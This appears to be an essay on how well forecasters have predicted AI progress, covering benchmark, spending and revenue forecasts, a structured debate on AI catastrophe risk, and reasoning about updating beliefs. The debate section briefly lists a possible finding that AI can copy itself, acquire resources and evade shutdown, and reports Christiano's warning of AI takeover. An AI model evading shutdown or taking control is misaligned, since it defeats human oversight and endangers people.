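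The participants' written arguments suggest that many of them understood the trend and expected it to end, even though their forecasts look like exponential growth bias. One team calculated that the largest experiment of 2021 would have had to cost $0.2–1.5 billion to stay on an earlier trend, and noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Others wrote that costs had been stuck near $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, or that developers would run out of text to train on. These were sensible reasons, even though spending kept growing. Some participants just multiplied the current cost by a modest factor, which is closer to the mistake people make in experiments on that bias.

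The assumption has a large effect on dates. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses the way models improve with more computation to estimate how much transformative AI needs. Its median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs. When Hadshar used the tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress instead, the median moved to 2052 with the experts' figures and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Spending growth made the most difference. Hadshar did the same with Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and the superforecasters' figures gave a median of about 2090, compared with Cotra's 2050.

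The superforecasters were more sceptical than either model. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a median probability of 3.75% to transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output grew by more than 15%. They gave 3% to growth that fast by 2100, even though that period includes every year up to 2070. Such inconsistent answers were probably quick impressions, so they deserve less weight than the same people's forecasts on questions they had studied for months.

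People who expected fast growth in spending also made mistakes. Cotra's 2020 report assumed a $1 billion training run by 2025, though by 2022 she doubted it, and the Planned Obsolescence post called a run of that size likely by 2025. In July 2026, the highest cost on Poleg's chart was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The chart may be missing expensive runs, since companies disclose little about their newest models. On current estimates, these forecasts were about two times too high, while the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was more than ten times too low.

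### Forecasting test scores

Forecasters had made similar errors in an earlier contest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked superforecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected the best score on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. On MATH, where the best model had scored about 7% at the start of 2021, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

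The superforecasters had some reason to expect slow progress on MATH. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. A year later he made new forecasts, and the July 2023 results fell near the middle of them, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Sarma and colleagues note that superforecasters still underestimated progress that year.

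The most accurate group forecast came from people who were already convinced that AI was advancing quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. They overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on a test of hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual).

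However, the forecasters in this group who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The whole group was wrong about some of AI's effects. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half of the actual $30.4 billion. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

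The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel began forecasting later in 2025, and most of its members were too cautious. Todd, who joined in August, has compared his own answers and those of other panelists with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
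| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected a time horizon of six hours, which he thinks is on track. His forecast that AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of the year is the only one that may prove too high. He attributes his early mistakes partly to doubt about which trend to extend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether that would last. He often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster trend continued.

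His other explanation is closer to exponential growth bias. He had not fully appreciated that when scores rise exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first step as a gain of two points would expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12% in the same time. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected this error.

Cotra also chose a forecast between the slower and faster trends. On 14 January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, which she raised slightly in case the recent acceleration was real. A four-month doubling time would have given about 46 hours.

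In February, METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On 5 March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too low, and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, but only four reliably. No measurement had passed 24 hours when she wrote. METR's original suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so although her first forecast looks wrong, it may never be possible to score it exactly on the test she had in mind.

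### A famous problem decades early

The largest apparent miss is in mathematics. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and Todd thinks formal validation could take several years.

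If the proof is correct, the median researcher's forecast was 28 years too late. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such rapid progress, and Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". If the proof is wrong, the median forecast could still turn out to be right, though it would remain hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to have solved hundreds of other open problems.

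### When progress was slower than predicted

In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 40 years later. In 1965 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Four decades after that deadline, they still cannot. Simon knew the technology better than almost anyone, so expertise in building AI is not enough to predict when it will reach a given ability. He was also extrapolating from a few early programs, without the decades of measurements that forecasters have now.

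Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious to him that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists ten years later. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only the reading of scans, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to doctors and patients, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. Hinton based a forecast about the whole job on one task, and anyone who uses AI test scores to predict when mass unemployment will arrive risks making the same mistake.

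Self-driving cars needed to handle rare situations far more reliably than their promoters expected. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in 2025, with its own employees in the cars. The technology existed by 2020, when Waymo, a rival, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix. The forecasts failed because expanding from one city to several took years.

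Musk's predictions about AI in general have also been too early. In 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, and in 2024 he expected it to be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025. Some researchers now say that AGI already exists, but hardly anyone claims that AI had surpassed the smartest human at everything by the end of 2025.

In 2016, AI Impacts' first survey asked researchers when AI would reach a range of specific milestones. Planned Obsolescence judges their forecasts reasonably well calibrated overall, though games and robotics advanced more slowly than they expected, and language and programming advanced faster. Forecasts in the 2022 survey were less accurate. Researchers thought it would take years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer simple factual questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could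 do both within months.

### How AI 2027 has done

Unlike most ambitious forecasts, *AI 2027* makes many detailed predictions that people can check along the way. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. Todd cites the group's later estimate of 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

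The scenario appeared in April 2025, so an event it placed in December 2027 was 32 months away. At 65% of the predicted pace, the event would take 49 months and happen in May 2029. At 90%, it would happen in spring 2028. These estimates are based on a constant pace, but much of the scenario's later progress depends on AI speeding up research. If AI speeds up research less than in the scenario, the delay would be longer.

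A single percentage also hides large differences. In the scenario, the leading AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually around $65 billion. By the group's latest estimate, AI's contribution to research is also ahead of the scenario. The authors' median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates, so somewhat slower progress is roughly what they expected. The group graded its own work, and its boldest predictions, which are about 2027 itself, cannot be checked yet.

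### Why slow forecasts fail first

Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 milestones an even chance of happening within ten years. If the chance is the same every year, about 19 of the milestones will have happened after three years. To someone who scores only the milestones reached so far, all 19 forecasts will look too slow, because each milestone came before its median date, even though the forecasts were correct.

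The 2054 forecast for a famous mathematical problem can mislead in this way, because only early success could have settled it by now. Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid this problem, because slow progress would have counted against optimistic forecasts. Steinhardt's contest and the tournament's benchmark questions were of this kind, and the forecasts were still too low. These errors are therefore better evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate AI than a list of milestones reached early.

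Optimistic forecasts can be proved wrong quickly only if their deadlines are close, as Musk's were. A prediction of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 cannot be proved wrong before 2028, and a mistaken prediction of transformative AI by 2040 could seem credible until 2041.

Nearly all the underestimates were about test scores, spending or revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected little change in the wider economy, where AI has not yet had a large visible effect on output or employment. Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 quite possible, wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". So far, sceptics have been right to doubt that good benchmark scores would soon transform the economy, even if they underestimated the scores.

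In November 2026, AI models still performed better on tests than at real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a trial in which its staff gave six AI models real tasks from their own jobs. None met the standard the staff set for an employee, not even the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Test scores have risen much faster than most people predicted, but forecasters still have to estimate how high scores must rise before AI can do the work.

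Accuracy on near-term questions doesn't show whose long-term views to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 settled questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, including the risk from AI. More of the tournament's questions will come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' view by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

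## What makes forecasters change their minds

If accuracy on near-term questions cannot show whose long-term views to trust, people who disagree might still persuade each other by argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's forecasts.

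Some readers of those results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. The Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive debate in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024.

### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI to debate whether it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

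The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each of them had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's position. By the end, each group could give the other's best arguments much as the other group would have given them. Their estimates had barely changed:

| Group | Median chance of catastrophe at the start | At the end |
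|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The debate probably caused only part of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding therefore explains little of the disagreement. But the organisers chose people with strongly opposed views, so the result is weak evidence about people in the middle, who may be easier to persuade.

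### Expecting the world to change slowly

Much of the disagreement about catastrophe turned out to be about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

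The groups also disagreed about how likely world output was to grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median estimate was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics. The lowest estimate in the concerned group (15%) was above the highest among the sceptics (11.2%).

The sceptics expected the last few per cent of tasks to need people for a long time, robots to lag behind software, and companies and governments to take years to adopt new systems. They tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the precedent of large mammals going extinct on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that people would survive alongside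 something much more intelligent than themselves.

This is the familiar dispute over priors, and eight weeks of discussion produced little new evidence about which prior was right. The two groups disagreed much less in their longer-term forecasts. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery within a thousand years.

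### Which events would have moved each side

Participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for events by 2030 that might change people's minds, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The table gives each group's median chance of catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens, compared with 25% and 0.1% at the start:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 0.1% |
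| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 40% | 0.2% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 17% | 1.3% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 0.1% |

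The question about METR was the best at bringing the groups together, though not by much. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, who are 22.7 points apart. If METR finds these abilities, the concerned participant rises to 30.5% and the gap grows to about 30 points. If it doesn't, the same person falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19. The pair's combined probability for the finding is 22%, so the gap they should expect in 2030 is

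0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is only about 5% smaller than the gap they started with. No single near-term question accounted for more than about 5–10% of the disagreement between the groups. Several surprises together might account for more, but nobody asked the participants about combinations.

People may also be poor at predicting what will change their minds. The concerned participants said deadly AI disasters would raise the risk to 37% when they had ten minutes to consider them, but to 17% when they had an hour, perhaps because disasters could prompt governments to act. They often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered those estimates during the project because policymakers were paying attention.

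### Whether the dispute is really about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people disagree about transformative AI mainly because they hold different views of technological history, and only secondarily because they disagree about the technology. They identify three non-technical questions behind the dispute: whether intelligence can exist without biology, over what period it is sensible to make predictions, and whether technology as a whole keeps accelerating or levels off.

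The belief that progress accelerates dates from well before computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil's version is more careful, because he accepts that each technology levels off and argues that a new one always takes over. But he also calls the outcome humanity's destiny, a claim that no chart of past progress could establish.

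The debate between sceptics and concerned participants partly supports Fisher and Severini. The two groups agree about what AI will be able to do by 2100 but differ by 405 years on when it will take over from humans, so they must disagree about more than software. Still, some of the sceptics' reasons were technical, including the difficulty of robotics and the limited supply of training data.

Technical facts matter more among people who already share a view of history. For example, an earlier or later slowdown in the growth of computing power can move a forecast by several years, whatever the forecaster thinks of Adams or Kurzweil. Whether Anthropic's progress has really doubled is also a question about measurements. Fisher and Severini accept that disputes over how far current methods can scale are highly technical.

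They also go too far in calling the historical disagreement subjective. Whether growth accelerated steadily before 1500 is a factual question, even though the population data are too poor to answer it. They are right that anyone who calls transformative AI inevitable has a heavy burden of proof. But someone who gives it a 20% chance within five years has much less to prove, and a sceptic who gives it 1% also has to defend an assumption about how technology develops.

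### When feelings lag behind conclusions

People's intuitions can also conflict with their reasoning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. When he first heard about the risk in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the arguments strong, but still had a gut expectation that life would go on as normal. At the time, he took this as a sign that the arguments might be wrong.

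Carlsmith now gives his gut less weight because he has felt surprised by things he had confidently predicted. In April 2023, for instance, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated village, where the characters held a Valentine's Day party. Reading about it made him feel more strongly that he might be living in a simulation himself. Yet if asked a year earlier, he would have said such an experiment was very likely, so he learned almost nothing new from a more vivid example of what he already expected.

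Much intuitive disbelief about early timelines may disappear once forecasters encounter a more capable system. A forecaster who expects this to happen soon has little reason to rely on that disbelief now.

Carlsmith makes the point precise with a rule from probability theory. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2035. She is 80% sure that much better systems will appear within two years, and she expects to say 50% once she has seen them. If they don't appear, she'll stay at 10%. Her probability today should then be

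0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Her actual 10% is far too low for someone with those expectations. She can correct this by changing her answer for today, or by changing what she expects:

| Chance that better systems appear | Her probability if they do | Her probability if they don't | Consistent probability today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0% | 10% |

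To stay at 10%, she must therefore think better systems unlikely, or expect to be largely unimpressed when they arrive.

Carlsmith found a similar mistake in his own work. He had published estimates of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% if he were faced with such AI. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and concluded that 5% was too low.

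The rule also limits how often large changes of mind should happen. Nobody should give more than a one in *x* chance that their probability will become *x* times as large. A person at 10% can give at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%. A sceptic who ended the debate at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance of ever agreeing with the concerned group's 20%. The same limit applies to the probability that disaster won't happen, so someone who is 99.99% certain of disaster can give at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

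### What the rule cannot do

The rule allows changes in a predictable direction. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect to be 100% sure after reading tomorrow's newspaper. This is consistent with the rule because the small chance of a fall to zero balances the likely small rise. It can also be reasonable to expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, in which a boat is heading towards a possible waterfall. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall and a 10% chance that any waterfall is deadly, so the risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so a mile downstream. The passenger expects to see no sign, and the risk will then rise to 10%. A jump to 50% would need further explanation.

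Consistency also doesn't show which number is right. The forecaster at 10% could satisfy the rule by deciding that her future self would be overreacting. Someone with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely after takeoff, but shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith trusts his future self more on AI because that self will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement. Familiarity can also make people underreact, since a machine that once sounded terrifying may seem ordinary by the time it arrives.

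People rarely mean very small probabilities precisely. Someone pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10^50 and then change it to one in 10^40. This ten-billion-fold increase, made without new evidence, only shows that the person was making up numbers. If an old estimate was wrong, Carlsmith thinks it is better to admit it than to stay near it for the sake of consistency.

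### The changes of mind in November 2026

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, led several prominent forecasters to revise their views publicly. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave three days of talks and an interview in which he predicted very rapid progress soon and said AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until safety and security were much better. By 19 November the news had reached the defence press, where *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

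Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but thought many were months late. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how much AI was speeding up their research, and he asked what people had expected METR to find.

Under Carlsmith's rule, the answer to that question determines how far a forecaster should have moved. Suppose a forecaster would give a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a 55% chance if METR found that progress had doubled, and 15% if it hadn't. If they had thought a doubling 75% likely, they should have started at 45%, and finding that it had doubled should have added only 10 points. If they had thought it 25% likely, they should have started at 25% and moved up by 30 points.

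The study contained new information, because it covered unreleased models and found more acceleration than METR or the AI Futures Project had expected. An outside evaluator's judgement should also count for more than a company's account of itself. Mowshowitz's criticism applies more strongly to people who had ignored Anthropic's earlier estimates, which already showed a clear speed-up.

Other writers had reasons to change their forecasts less, or not at all. Toby Ord estimates the speed-up at only about 1.4-fold, and Ramez Naam doubts that it can sustain itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think faster research at one company hardly affects the main question, because they expect adoption to be slow however good the models become. People who distrust evidence they cannot see also had a reason to wait, given Anthropic's redactions.

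These positions are reasonable as long as some result could change them. Another year of progress at twice the old rate would count against Ord's reading. Evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view would have to be different, such as companies replacing whole jobs within months of a new model's release.

### Overreaction and following the crowd

Mowshowitz also worried that some people had gone too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%. He said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He thought a plan was bad if it needed more time than that or if it failed when AI took longer.

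Forecasters can easily overreact when they count other people's reactions as new evidence. Suppose the results of METR's study are three times as likely if short timelines are right as if they are wrong. A forecaster at 20% should move to 43%. She then hears that Lifland and Christiano raised their estimates after reading the same study. If she triples the odds again for each of them, she ends up at 87% because she has counted one study three times. Their views should move her further only to the extent that they know something she doesn't or understand the study better. Sceptics can make the same mistake when they take reassurance from how many of their colleagues didn't change their minds.

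Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group's most informative near-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. They think the participants were probably not just conforming. If someone whose reasoning you trust has changed their view, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. So a change of mind may spread quickly within one camp without reaching the other. Christiano was one of the five safety researchers named in the debate. If three of them had become much less worried, the median concerned participant would have cut their risk estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not have changed theirs. Someone whose estimate wouldn't have changed if Christiano had become less worried has little reason to change it if he becomes more worried, and would need to look at the measurements instead.
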